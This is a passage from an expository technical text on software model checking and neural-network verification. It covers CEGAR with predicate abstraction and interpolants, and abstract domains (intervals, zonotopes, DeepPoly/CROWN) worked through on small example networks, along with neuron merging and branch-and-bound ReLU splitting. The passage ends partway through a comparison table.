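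They define three ways of ranking refinements and ask whether picking the best one at every step leads to the best final abstraction. For two of the rankings, it does not. In one of their examples, the tool excludes one path by refining the abstraction late in the program. It then has to refine an earlier point to exclude a second path, and a suitable refinement there would have excluded both. The third ranking prefers the weakest descriptions that still exclude the path, and with it, picking the best refinement at every step does lead to the best final abstraction. This can be slow, however, since splitting off only the bad states of the counter follows the same principle and takes 49 rounds.

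### Finding predicates in a proof

A program, unlike a chip, can have infinitely many states, so a tool needs a finite way to describe groups of them. SLAM, which Microsoft developed to check Windows device drivers, uses *predicates*, statements such as x > 0 that are true or false in each state. In *predicate abstraction*, two states at the same point in the program belong to the same group if every chosen predicate has the same value in both. As *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* explains, SLAM translates a C program into a "Boolean program" that has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only true-or-false variables, one for each predicate. Where the original program tests a condition that the predicates don't cover, the Boolean program may take either branch.

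Suppose a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. Its code acquires the lock if x > 0, does some other work, and then releases the lock if x > 0. SLAM begins with a single predicate, taken from this rule, that records whether the lock is held. The resulting Boolean program doesn't track x, so it can take either branch at each test. It can therefore skip acquiring the lock and then release it anyway.

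SLAM checks this path by building a logical formula that some input satisfies exactly when the real program can follow the path. Here the formula requires x > 0 to be false at the first test and true at the second, which is impossible because x is the same at both. SLAM extracts the predicate x > 0 from the proof of impossibility and adds it to the abstraction. In the new Boolean program, the two tests always give the same result, and the rule holds.

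*Abstractions from proofs* (Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, 2004) extended another model checker, BLAST, with a more systematic way to extract predicates. An impossible path is cut at some point, and a formula A describes the steps before the cut while a formula B describes the steps after it. Because the path is impossible, A and B contradict each other. An *interpolant* is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and mentions only what A and B have in common, which is the values of the program's variables at the cut. It is therefore a statement about the program's state at the cut that is true whenever a run arrives there along this path, and that rules out the rest of the path. For the lock, x ≤ 0 is an interpolant when the cut is between the two tests.

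A theorem by William Craig guarantees that any two contradictory formulas of first-order logic have an interpolant, and for many kinds of formula a tool can compute one from the proof of the contradiction. Henzinger and colleagues used this method to apply BLAST to C programs of more than 130,000 lines.

There is usually more than one interpolant, though. If we cut the counter's first spurious path just after the first step, then "x = 2", "x ≠ 51" and "x is even" all qualify. Which one a tool finds depends on how its prover searches.

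The method suited device drivers well because most of the rules they must follow concern the order of calls, so a few predicates about data are usually enough. In a test on 100 drivers and 80 rules, Microsoft's tool gave a definite answer in more than 97% of the 8,000 runs, each limited to 20 minutes. During the development of Windows 7 it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though Microsoft ran it after all its other tools. But SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, and in practice it could not prove properties that depend on linked data structures in memory.

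People also had to write the rules and a simplified model of the operating system around the driver. Early on, a senior manager complained that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules", although summer interns later wrote rules that found real bugs. For one new driver interface, Microsoft's engineers wrote the rules while they were still designing it. If they couldn't express a rule naturally, they tried to change the interface to make it easier to verify.

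### When refinement never ends

Each refinement removes at least one spurious path, but a program can have infinitely many. Jhala and McMillan, in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, give an example, which looks like this in the notation used earlier:

```
x = i
y = j
while x != 0:
    x = x - 1
    y = y - 1
if i == j: assert y == 0
```

If i = j, then x and y start equal and stay equal, so y is 0 when the loop ends. A typical tool first examines the path that skips the loop and obtains predicates such as x = 0 and y = 0. These don't exclude the path that goes through the loop once, so the tool adds x = 1 and y = 1, then x = 2 and y = 2 for two passes, and so on forever. It never finds x = y, which would cover any number of passes. Interpolation can fail in the same way, because x = i − 1 and y = j − 1 are enough to exclude the path with one pass.

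To remedy this, Jhala and McMillan restrict the language the prover can use for its interpolants. At first it can use only small constants, or constants close to those in the program, and it can use larger ones only when no interpolant exists within the current limit. In the example, the prover can't use x = i − 1 because the constant 1 is not yet available, so it has to find something more general, such as x = y. They prove that if some finite set of predicates is enough to verify a program, this procedure will eventually find such a set.

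The evaluation used 13 small programs with loops. Two other tools verified none of them. BLAST verified 8 with ordinary interpolation and 12 with the restricted language. The remaining program needed the constant 200, and BLAST ran out of time before its limit on constants had risen that far.

The restriction works because, as Jhala and McMillan observe, the facts that hold throughout a loop rarely involve large constants. The counterexamples don't contain this general knowledge about programs. The restriction would help little with the counter, because Jhala and McMillan's language has only bounds on variables and on the difference between two variables. It can't express parity, so the tool would again have to exclude the odd numbers one by one.

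A tool can also get stuck on details irrelevant to the property. In *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, Ball, Podelski and Rajamani describe a program that begins with a loop that keeps adding 1 to x. The error comes later, behind one test that requires y = 25 and another that requires y ≠ 25, so no run can reach it. A tool that refines forwards from the start of the program generates x = 0, x = 1, x = 2 and so on, and never gets to the tests of y. An analysis with widening can succeed by discarding all information about x.

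But Ball and colleagues also compare refinement with an idealised form of widening, in which an oracle always knows which conditions to discard and when. They prove that if both methods work backwards from the error, refinement without an oracle can prove the safety of every program that the idealised widening can. However, the theorem covers only widening that discards conditions. Neither method has to come up with a new kind of description, which the counter requires.

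### One property or many

Cousot's *Verification by Abstract Interpretation* treats predicate abstraction as a special case of abstract interpretation. Predicate abstraction uses a finite domain, and a person or a tool has to supply the predicates for each program. A domain such as intervals does not depend on the program and can contain infinitely many descriptions, so the analyser may need widening to finish.

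Interval analysis cannot prove the counter safe, whatever widening is used, because the best interval for its values, [0, 98], contains 51. A domain that records whether a number is even or odd proves the counter safe immediately, and would work as well for any other program whose safety depends on parity, but the analyser must already include this domain. A CEGAR tool can start without it and still finish, after 49 refinements.

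Some false alarms don't come from any single path, which makes the two approaches harder to combine. Manevich and colleagues consider a domain that can record either a variable's exact value or nothing about it. One branch of a program sets x to 2, the other sets it to 4, and a later assertion holds for both values. When the branches meet, the analyser loses the value of x and raises a false alarm. But it proves the assertion if it replays either branch alone, so there is no spurious path to repair. Manevich and colleagues therefore restrict their method to domains that can represent "2 or 4" exactly. Cousot, Ganty and Raskin, in *Fixpoint-Guided Abstraction Refinements*, build refinement into the fixpoint computation instead. They prove that their algorithm is more precise than CEGAR, and it doesn't require the descriptions to divide the states into separate groups.

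An abstraction adapted to one property is short, unlike Astrée's huge file of constraints, so a person can more easily use it to understand the program. SLAM needed two predicates for the lock, and a reader can see from them that the rule holds because the driver acquires and releases the lock under the same condition. SLAM left out everything the rule didn't require, including the data that the driver processes in between, and it would build a different abstraction for a different rule.

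A successful proof of a property may not make clear why the property holds. The 51 groups from splitting off the odd numbers prove that the counter is safe just as rigorously as the three groups based on parity. But a reader would have to look through the 51 groups and notice that the one large group consists of the even numbers.

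## Over-approximating a neural network

An analyser handles a neural network much as it handles any other program. It describes the set of permitted inputs, applies an abstract transformer for each layer in order, and checks whether the description of the outputs lies inside the specification. Networks typically have no loops, so the analyser needs only one pass through the layers, without fixpoints or widening. But every ReLU is a branch, and a large network has millions of them. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares networks to circuits because networks lack the constructs of a programming language but can be enormous.

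### Why the older domains did not carry over

The octagons and polyhedra from program analysis are poorly suited to neural networks. A neuron may add up hundreds of values with weights such as 0.121 and −2.104, and an octagon can't record such a sum because it can only bound ±x ± y. In their monograph, Singh and colleagues report that octagons are as imprecise as plain intervals on these weighted sums and require more computation. Polyhedra can record any weighted sum exactly, but the computation required by their best transformer for ReLU grows exponentially. Gehr and colleagues report that an analysis with polyhedra took several days even on their smallest networks, which had 60 neurons.

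An analyser loses no precision at a ReLU if the bounds [l, u] on the input z determine its sign. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. If l < 0 < u, the graph has a kink that no single linear formula can describe. Researchers therefore wanted domains that handle weighted sums exactly and with little computation, and lose as little precision as possible at the kinks.

Most domains designed for neural networks lack a best description for each set, so the analyses rely on γ alone. Zonotopes and linear bounds, the two most common of these domains, also have no best transformer for a ReLU whose input range spans zero. Designers have to choose among several sound rules, and the choice affects what the analyser can prove.

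### The robustness specification

A change to an image that a person would barely notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image is an *adversarial example*. A common specification, *local robustness*, rules out adversarial examples close to one given input. Take an input x that the network N correctly assigns to label t, and a distance ε. The precondition φ contains every input x′ with

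|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i,

and the postcondition ψ requires the output for t to exceed the output for every other label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.1 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of the others.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) considers images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel would give 2^784 images to test. Gehr and colleagues use a different φ, which allows any pixel brighter than 1 − δ to become brighter. For one image of an 8 and δ = 0.085, this affects only 84 pixels but allows more than 10^1154 images.

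A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so it implies nothing about the same digit in someone else's handwriting. A global specification would give a stronger guarantee, but Singh and colleagues note that one is hard to write for images because a single pixel has no clear meaning.

### Three analyses of one network

The following network is part of the running example in the 2019 paper. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1].

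```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The true range of y is [0, 2], which we can work out by hand. The sum of two ReLUs is the largest of four numbers: zero, the first input, the second input, and their sum. So y is the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2x1. None of these can exceed 2, and y reaches both 0 and 2.

For a weighted sum, interval analysis multiplies each interval by its weight, swapping the two bounds if the weight is negative, and adds the results. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range over [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 range over [0, 2], and the analyser reports [0, 4] for y. But y cannot reach 4, because h1 is 2 only when x2 = 1 and h2 is 2 only when x2 = −1. The analyser includes 4 because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x2.

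A *zonotope* keeps some of that information. It expresses every value as a centre plus multiples of shared *noise symbols*, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1:

x = a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₖeₖ.

The range of x is a₀ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values |a₁| + … + |aₖ|. A weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same form, so this step is exact. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, derived the rule

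h = λz + μ + μe_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

If we plot h against z, this is a parallelogram. Its lower edge passes through the kink at the origin, and its upper edge passes through the two end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The new noise symbol represents the uncertainty about where in the parallelogram the true value lies. The 2018 paper proves that the slope λ gives the parallelogram the smallest area.

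In the example, x1 = e₁ and x2 = e₂, and both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2]. Therefore λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, which gives

h1 = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃

h2 = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄

y = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄.

The e₂ terms cancel. The remaining coefficients add up to 2, so y lies between 1 − 2 and 1 + 2, and the analyser returns [−1, 3].

The third method stores two *linear bounds* for each neuron, one below it and one above it, written in terms of earlier neurons. It also stores a numerical interval. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the upper bound is

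h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph bends upwards, so it can't rise above this line between the two points. For the lower bound, any line h ≥ az with a between 0 and 1 is sound. DeepPoly, the analyser from the 2019 paper, uses a = 0 or a = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for a = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for a = 1. In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the areas are equal, in which case DeepPoly uses a = 0. Each hidden neuron therefore satisfies 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5z + 1.

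To bound y, the analyser replaces each neuron by its bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain:

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0, so the result is [0, 3]. This *back-substitution* has to take signs into account. For example, to find an upper bound on h1 − h2, the analyser must use the upper line for h1 and the lower line for h2, which gives 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 ≤ 2. This bound is exact because h1 − h2 equals 2 when both inputs are 1.

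| Analysis | Stored for each neuron | Range for y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | two numbers | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | a centre and one coefficient per noise symbol | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly) | two linear expressions and two numbers | [0, 3] |
| True range | | [0, 2] |

Neither intervals nor zonotopes are always better. Here, only the zonotope proves y < 3.5, and only the intervals prove y > −0.5. The zonotope loses precision at each ReLU because a sloping parallelogram that covers the kink has to dip below zero. This lets h1 and h2 range over [−1, 2], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The zonotope gains precision when noise symbols cancel, as e₂ did. Since both results are sound, an analyser can run both methods and keep the overlap, which is [0, 3] here.

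The result from linear bounds depends on which lower line is chosen. CROWN, which uses the same kind of bounds, chooses a = 1 when the two areas are equal. That gives y ≥ 2x1 ≥ −2, a looser bound than either of the other methods gives. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Here the slope is 1/2, so y ≥ x1 ≥ −1, and the range is [−1, 3], the same as the zonotope's. According to the 2019 paper, Fast-Lin and the 2018 zonotope rule are equally precise on feedforward ReLU networks in general.

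Keeping both lower lines would be more precise, but back-substitution would then have to cover every combination of them, so a sum of p neurons with positive weights would have 2^p lower bounds. Another domain, *star sets*, keeps both lines and finds the range by linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. This takes longer and would not improve the upper bound in the example. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the three lines allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, so y can still be 3, although both neurons actually output 1.

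The remaining error arises because each rule covers only one ReLU. A rule covering both neurons could include the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Singh and colleagues describe such multi-neuron rules, which become more precise as the groups of neurons get larger. Verifiers can also gain precision by splitting the problem into cases, as the next section explains.

For a classifier, the ranges of the outputs may not show which output is largest. The full example in the 2019 paper feeds h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 into two more ReLUs, p and q, and the network's outputs are p + q + 1 and q. DeepPoly finds the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap. But the first output is always larger, because the difference between them is p + 1, which is at least 1. DeepPoly therefore bounds the difference between outputs instead of comparing their ranges.

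### From AI2 to DeepPoly

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied abstraction and refinement to a neural network in 2010, but according to Gehr and colleagues, the method had worked only on a network with six neurons. The leading tool in 2017 was Reluplex, a complete verifier based on a constraint solver. It could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and did not support convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

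AI2, which Gehr and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich, was the first sound analyser to handle convolutional networks. It treated a ReLU as a program analyser treats a branch, cutting the shape at z = 0, setting z to zero in the negative part, and joining the two parts into one shape. With zonotopes, both the cut and the join lose precision. To limit the loss, AI2 could keep several zonotopes separate, up to a fixed number.

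The team tested AI2 on brightened images, with ten images and six values of δ for each network. On a digit classifier with 1,800 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 specifications using intervals, 43 using a single zonotope, and 45 using sets of up to 64 zonotopes. Reluplex proved none when given an hour for each specification, although it found real counterexamples to some. AI2 also analysed convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons, taking at most an hour per specification.

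AI2 proved fewer specifications as δ increased. We can't tell from this how many of the unproved ones were false, because AI2 is incomplete (it can fail to prove a true specification) and larger regions are also more likely to contain real adversarial examples.

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare ways of training networks to resist a particular attack. For each network, they measured how far an image could move in the attack's direction before AI2 could no longer prove that the label stayed the same. The average was 0.026 for ordinary training and 0.209 for the best of three defences. This distance depends on AI2's precision as well as on the network, so a low value may mean only that AI2 was imprecise.

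The zonotope rule from 2018 replaced AI2's cutting and joining with a single formula. Because the formula changes only one neuron's expression, an analyser can apply it to all the neurons in a layer in parallel. The resulting tool, DeepZ, proved 97% of the specifications for a network with 88,500 neurons at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average, though this network's training method makes proofs easier. DeepZ rounds its bounds outwards, so its proofs hold for the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

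Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). They searched for the largest ε at which CROWN could prove robustness, instead of fixing ε. Choosing the lower line separately for each ReLU increased this ε by up to 26% over Fast-Lin. On a network for colour photographs with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, for example, the average rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. CROWN could analyse networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

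CROWN also works for smooth functions such as tanh, which some networks use instead of ReLU. If the curve bends downwards over the whole input range, CROWN can use the straight line between its end points as the lower bound and any tangent as the upper bound. If the curve bends upwards, the tangent is the lower bound and the straight line is the upper bound. If the range includes both kinds of bend, CROWN searches for a suitable tangent through each end point. Analysing networks with smooth functions took only about 20% longer than analysing ReLU networks.

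DeepPoly followed in January 2019, and the 2025 monograph treats it and CROWN as one domain. On a digit classifier with 1,810 neurons and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the specifications, compared with 46% for DeepZ. On a network with tanh and ε = 0.015, DeepPoly proved 94% and DeepZ 1%.

The results in the 2019 paper include exceptions to Singh and colleagues' claim that DeepPoly is more precise than its competitors on all their benchmarks. On a convolutional network with about 34,700 neurons, trained to make proofs easier, DeepZ proved 79% of the specifications at ε = 0.2 and DeepPoly proved 78%. DeepZ took 7 seconds on average and DeepPoly took 61. At ε = 0.3, DeepPoly was ahead again, proving 43% to DeepZ's 37%.

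DeepPoly spends most of its time on back-substitution. The time needed for a single neuron grows with the number of layers and the square of the number of neurons in the widest layer. An analyser can save time by stopping the substitution early and using the numerical intervals stored at that layer, but this usually loosens the bounds. In the example, stopping at h1 and h2 would give [0, 4] again.

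### Domains in use in 2025 and 2026

The monograph by Singh and colleagues covers more than a dozen domains for networks, many of them variations on zonotopes and star sets. *Octatopes* limit the constraints on the noise symbols to those an octagon can express, which makes their linear programs faster to solve than those for star sets. *Polynomial zonotopes* allow products of noise symbols, so they can describe curved shapes. *Tropical polyhedra* are unusual because they are exact for ReLU but lose precision on weighted sums. Intervals are still useful because they are very fast to compute. Many verifiers try them first and use a slower domain only if intervals fail.

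Attention layers, which are central to modern language models, need additional rules. An attention layer computes weighted averages of the vectors that represent the words in a text. It finds the weights by taking dot products of vectors and applying the *softmax* function, which turns a list of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ)/(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The dot products are a problem because both vectors depend on the input. In an ordinary layer, the analyser multiplies an uncertain value by a fixed weight, so the result is still linear. But if x1 = e₁ and x2 = e₂, their product is e₁e₂, which a zonotope can't express. The analyser can replace the product with a new noise symbol, since it also lies between −1 and 1, but this loses its connection to x1 and x2. Softmax introduces exponentials and a division. If the analyser bounds each attention weight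 separately, it also loses the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues introduced *multi-norm zonotopes*, which have specialised rules for both the dot product and softmax. They also add a second kind of noise symbol, which is useful when φ limits the overall size of a change rather than the change to each coordinate. Suppose x1 and x2 must satisfy x1² + x2² ≤ 1. An ordinary zonotope can't represent this disc exactly. If it uses the surrounding square, the upper bound for x1 + x2 is 2. A multi-norm zonotope sets x1 = κ₁ and x2 = κ₂ and requires the vector (κ₁, κ₂) to have a length of at most 1. The largest value of a weighted sum of these symbols is then the length of the vector of weights. For x1 + x2, this gives the exact maximum, √(1² + 1²), which is about 1.41. CROWN handles such regions in a similar way when it evaluates its final linear bound over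 the inputs.

These rules make it possible to analyse an attention layer, but verifiers do not yet scale to a full model, as Ladner and Althoff's layer-by-layer work on small language models illustrates.

For image classifiers, recent progress has come from faster implementations of the same domains. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) describe DeepPoly as one of the most widely used methods for certifying networks. They noticed that an analyser repeats much of its work unnecessarily. For example, the connections between a network's layers are usually enough to determine which neurons can appear in a bound. Their tool, Scepter, works this out once for each architecture and generates a specialised program that it can reuse for other weights and input regions.

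Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on two well-known image classifiers, ResNet50 (2.94 million neurons) and VGG-16 (13.6 million). The largest network any other DeepPoly tool in the comparison could analyze had about 968,000 neurons. On networks both could handle, Scepter was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a leading implementation of linear bounds.

An analysis can finish without proving the specification, however. In exact arithmetic, Scepter provably computes the same bounds as the general version of the analysis. If DeepPoly's bounds are too loose for a specification, Scepter is also inconclusive, only sooner. The speed helps more when a verifier divides the input region into many parts and analyses each one. With a limit of 25 seconds per specification, Scepter used this method to prove 68 specifications on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time.

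## Refining the abstraction of a neural network

When a neural network verifier's bounds are too loose to prove a specification, it can refine its abstraction and try again, as program verifiers do. It can refine the structure by starting with a smaller network in place of the real one and adding neurons where the smaller network is too crude. Or it can refine the bounds, as the leading verifiers now do, by keeping every neuron and dividing the problem into cases in which tighter bounds hold.

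### Merging neurons

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verifier kept the network's structure and covered the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, with rectangles. It refined the rectangles after a spurious counterexample. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, report that the choice of refinement was arbitrary. Their own method instead reduces the number of neurons.

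Suppose a network N has one output, and we want to prove that N(x) ≤ c for all permitted inputs x. Elboher and colleagues build a smaller network N′ with

N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every x.

If N′ never exceeds c, neither does N. Many other specifications fit this form once we add a few neurons. For example, to prove that an output y2 never exceeds y1 or y3, we can add up ReLU(y2 − y1) and ReLU(y2 − y3). The sum is positive exactly when y2 exceeds at least one of the other two, so it is enough to prove that the sum never exceeds 0.

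Merging two arbitrary neurons could lower the output for some inputs, which would make the proof unsound. Increasing a neuron's value may raise the output through one connection and lower it through another, so the tool copies neurons until each has only one effect. It first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. Then, working backwards from the output, the tool copies a neuron again if it feeds both neurons that raise the output and neurons that lower it. The network still computes the same function but can be up to four times as large. Every hidden neuron now belongs to one of four kinds, depending on the sign of its outgoing weights and on whether increasing its value raises or lowers the output.

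The tool can merge any two neurons of the same kind in the same layer. It adds their outgoing weights. For each incoming connection, it takes the larger of the two weights if the neurons raise the output, and the smaller if they lower it. This is sound as long as the incoming values are not negative, which is always true of the outputs of earlier ReLUs.

Take three neurons from one of Elboher and colleagues' examples, and suppose that each has an outgoing weight of 4 and that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1:

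```
v1 = ReLU(  x1 - 2*x2)
v2 = ReLU(4*x1 -   x2)
v3 = ReLU(2*x1 - 3*x2)
y  = 4*v1 + 4*v2 + 4*v3
```

All three neurons raise the output. To merge v1 and v3, the tool takes the larger of 1 and 2 as the weight for x1, and the larger of −2 and −3 as the weight for x2. The merged neuron is ReLU(2x1 − 2x2), with an outgoing weight of 4 + 4 = 8. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the original pair contributes 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 12 to the output, and the merged neuron contributes 8 × 2 = 16. If the tool also merges v2, the output becomes 12 × ReLU(4x1 − x2), with a single neuron remaining. At the same input, this gives 48, whereas the real network outputs 28.

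Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 40. The fully merged network violates this at (1, 0), but the real network does not, so the counterexample is spurious, and the tool has to separate one of the original neurons from the group. To choose one, it scores each neuron by multiplying the difference between its incoming weights and the merged weights by the difference between its value and the merged value at the counterexample. The merged neuron's value there is 4, while the values of v1, v2 and v3 are 1, 4 and 2. The largest products are 3 × 3 = 9 for v1, 0 for v2 and 2 × 2 = 4 for v3, so the tool separates v1. The new network's output is at most 4 × 1 + 8 × 4 = 36, which proves the property with two neurons instead of three.

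Separating v2 would have given an even tighter bound, 32, because v2 has the large weight that inflates the whole group. But v2 scores zero because the merged neuron matches it exactly. The score measures how badly the group represents each neuron, not how far the output would fall if that neuron left the group.

Elboher and colleagues tried two ways to choose the first, coarsest network. The first merges neurons until no two of the same kind remain in any layer, which leaves at most four per layer. The second merges the most similar neurons first and stops when the merged network violates the property on one of a set of sample inputs. Contrary to their expectation, the first method was almost always faster, perhaps because a verifier can check very coarse networks quickly. With either method, the refinement loop must end, because enough splits restore the original neurons.

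They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, and tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Given 90 questions about the networks' advice and a limit of 20 hours for each, Marabou solved 35 on its own and 58 with merging. On the questions that both versions solved, the median time fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The tool copies neurons before merging them, so the final merged networks averaged 385 neurons, more than the original 310 (300 hidden neurons plus inputs and outputs), but they were still much easier to verify.

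Merging had mixed results on 900 local robustness questions. It reduced the median time from about 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds on the questions both versions answered, and the final networks averaged only about 104 neurons. But Marabou answered only 805 questions with merging, compared with 893 without it. The tool finishes almost at once when the coarse network is enough for a proof, but otherwise it may spend hours on a series of networks that are all too coarse.

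Researchers have since also used merging to produce explanations, but it has not become the main approach to verification. Merging is not listed as a technique for any of the thirteen tools in the 2026 verification competition.

### Splitting ReLUs into cases

*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases and leaves the neurons in place. A ReLU is undecided if its input range includes both positive and negative values. The verifier treats the two signs as separate cases, and the ReLU is linear in each. It computes bounds for both cases, sets aside any case in which the bounds prove the property, and splits another undecided ReLU in those that remain.

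In the running example, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2. Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum is 2, but linear bounds give y ≤ x1 + 2, which allows y to be 3 when x1 = 1. At (1, 1), for example, the real output is 2.

The verifier first splits h1. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 is zero and only h2 contributes to y, which proves the property in this case. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 equals x1 + x2, but the bound on h2 is as loose as before, and the total can still reach 3 at (1, 1). Splitting h2 in this case completes the proof:

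| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| no split | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 |

Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the verifier needed only three final cases here because it never had to split h2 when h1 was zero. On a large network, avoiding unnecessary splits can greatly reduce the number of cases.

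Splitting every undecided ReLU leaves only linear problems, so branch and bound can turn an incomplete analysis into a complete verifier. The list of possible splits is fixed and finite, and the verifier only has to choose a good order. It never needs a new kind of description, such as the parity used to prove that the counter never reaches 51.

α,β-CROWN, which has won the verification competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines this method with CROWN's linear bounds. Instead of fixing the slope of each undecided ReLU's lower line at 0 or 1, it adjusts the slope by gradient ascent, the "α" in its name, to make the final bound as tight as possible. The "β" refers to a way of including the assumed signs in the bound calculation, so that a split can also tighten the bounds on other neurons. Since different cases don't depend on one another, a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of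 them in parallel.

Other tools search differently. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of signs cannot contain a violation, it records the combination that led to this result and avoids it in the rest of the search. PyRAT splits the input ranges when there are few inputs, and splits ReLUs on larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues describe Clip-and-Verify, a 2025 addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a case that the verifier has already ruled out. It reduced the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of control systems.

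### Using the counterexample to choose a split

The order of splits can determine whether there are a handful of cases to check or millions. In the running example, the spurious counterexample (1, 1) shows that h2 is responsible for the loose bound. The input to h1 there is 2, and the upper line 0.5z + 1 also gives 2, which is exact. The input to h2 is 0, so its true output is 0, but the upper line allows 1, so all the error at this point comes from h2.

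The proof above split h1 first, which left the bound at (1, 1) at 3. Splitting h2 first would have lowered it to 2 in both cases. The verifier would then have found a new spurious counterexample at (1, −1), where the entire error comes from h1. Both orders need two splits in such a small network, but only splitting h2 first removes a spurious counterexample at every step, as CEGAR is meant to do.

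An early attempt to use this information brought no improvement. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, added it to NeVer2, a verifier that uses star sets. Their tool first analyses the network with the loose description of every ReLU. If this doesn't prove the property, the tool picks a forbidden output that the abstraction allows and randomly samples inputs to find one whose real output is close to it. If that input is not a real counterexample, the tool estimates how much each neuron matters for the input with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method normally used to explain a network's predictions. It combines this estimate with the area of the triangle that describes each ReLU, selects six ReLUs to split exactly, and analyses the network once more.

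Demarchi and Guidotti compared two versions of this method with NeVer2's existing rule on nine ACAS Xu problems where the property was true but the loose analysis couldn't prove it. The existing rule, which also splits six ReLUs but chooses them by triangle area alone, proved all nine in 6 to 15 seconds each. The new versions involve chance, so they ran each one ten times per problem. One succeeded in 58 of its 90 runs and the other in 55, in similar times.

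Demarchi and Guidotti suggest that the new versions failed because they ranked all the neurons in advance. Splitting a ReLU in an early layer tightens the bounds in later layers, so a neuron that looked important may no longer need a split. The existing rule works layer by layer, so it reflects these changes. Their test was also small, and the tool refined the network only once instead of repeating the loop with new counterexamples.

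*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes a verifier that chooses a new split after each failed bound. Finding the counterexample takes little extra computation because CROWN's final bound is a linear formula in the inputs. The verifier finds the formula's worst point by setting each input to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of that input's weight, and then runs the real network at this point. If the violation is spurious, the verifier compares each undecided ReLU's upper line with its real output there and multiplies the gap by the neuron's weight in the bound. It then splits the ReLU with the largest product.

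The width of a neuron's input range can be a poor guide to this gap. Li and colleagues give the example of one neuron with an input range of [−2, 18] and another with [−4, 4]. If their inputs at the counterexample are 8 and 0, their upper lines give 9 and 2, which are errors of 1 and 2. A rule that prefers wide ranges would split the first neuron, even though the second has the larger error.

They ignore errors from the lower lines because α,β-CROWN already adjusts their slopes. When they included both kinds of error on one image classifier, the average number of splits on problems that both versions solved rose from 578 to 43,855.

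The results depend heavily on the network. Li and colleagues compared their rule with BaBSR, a standard rule that estimates how much a split would improve the bound, and with FSB, which tries out several candidate splits before choosing one:

| Network | BaBSR: mean splits | Li and colleagues: mean splits | FSB: mean splits |
|---|---|---|---|
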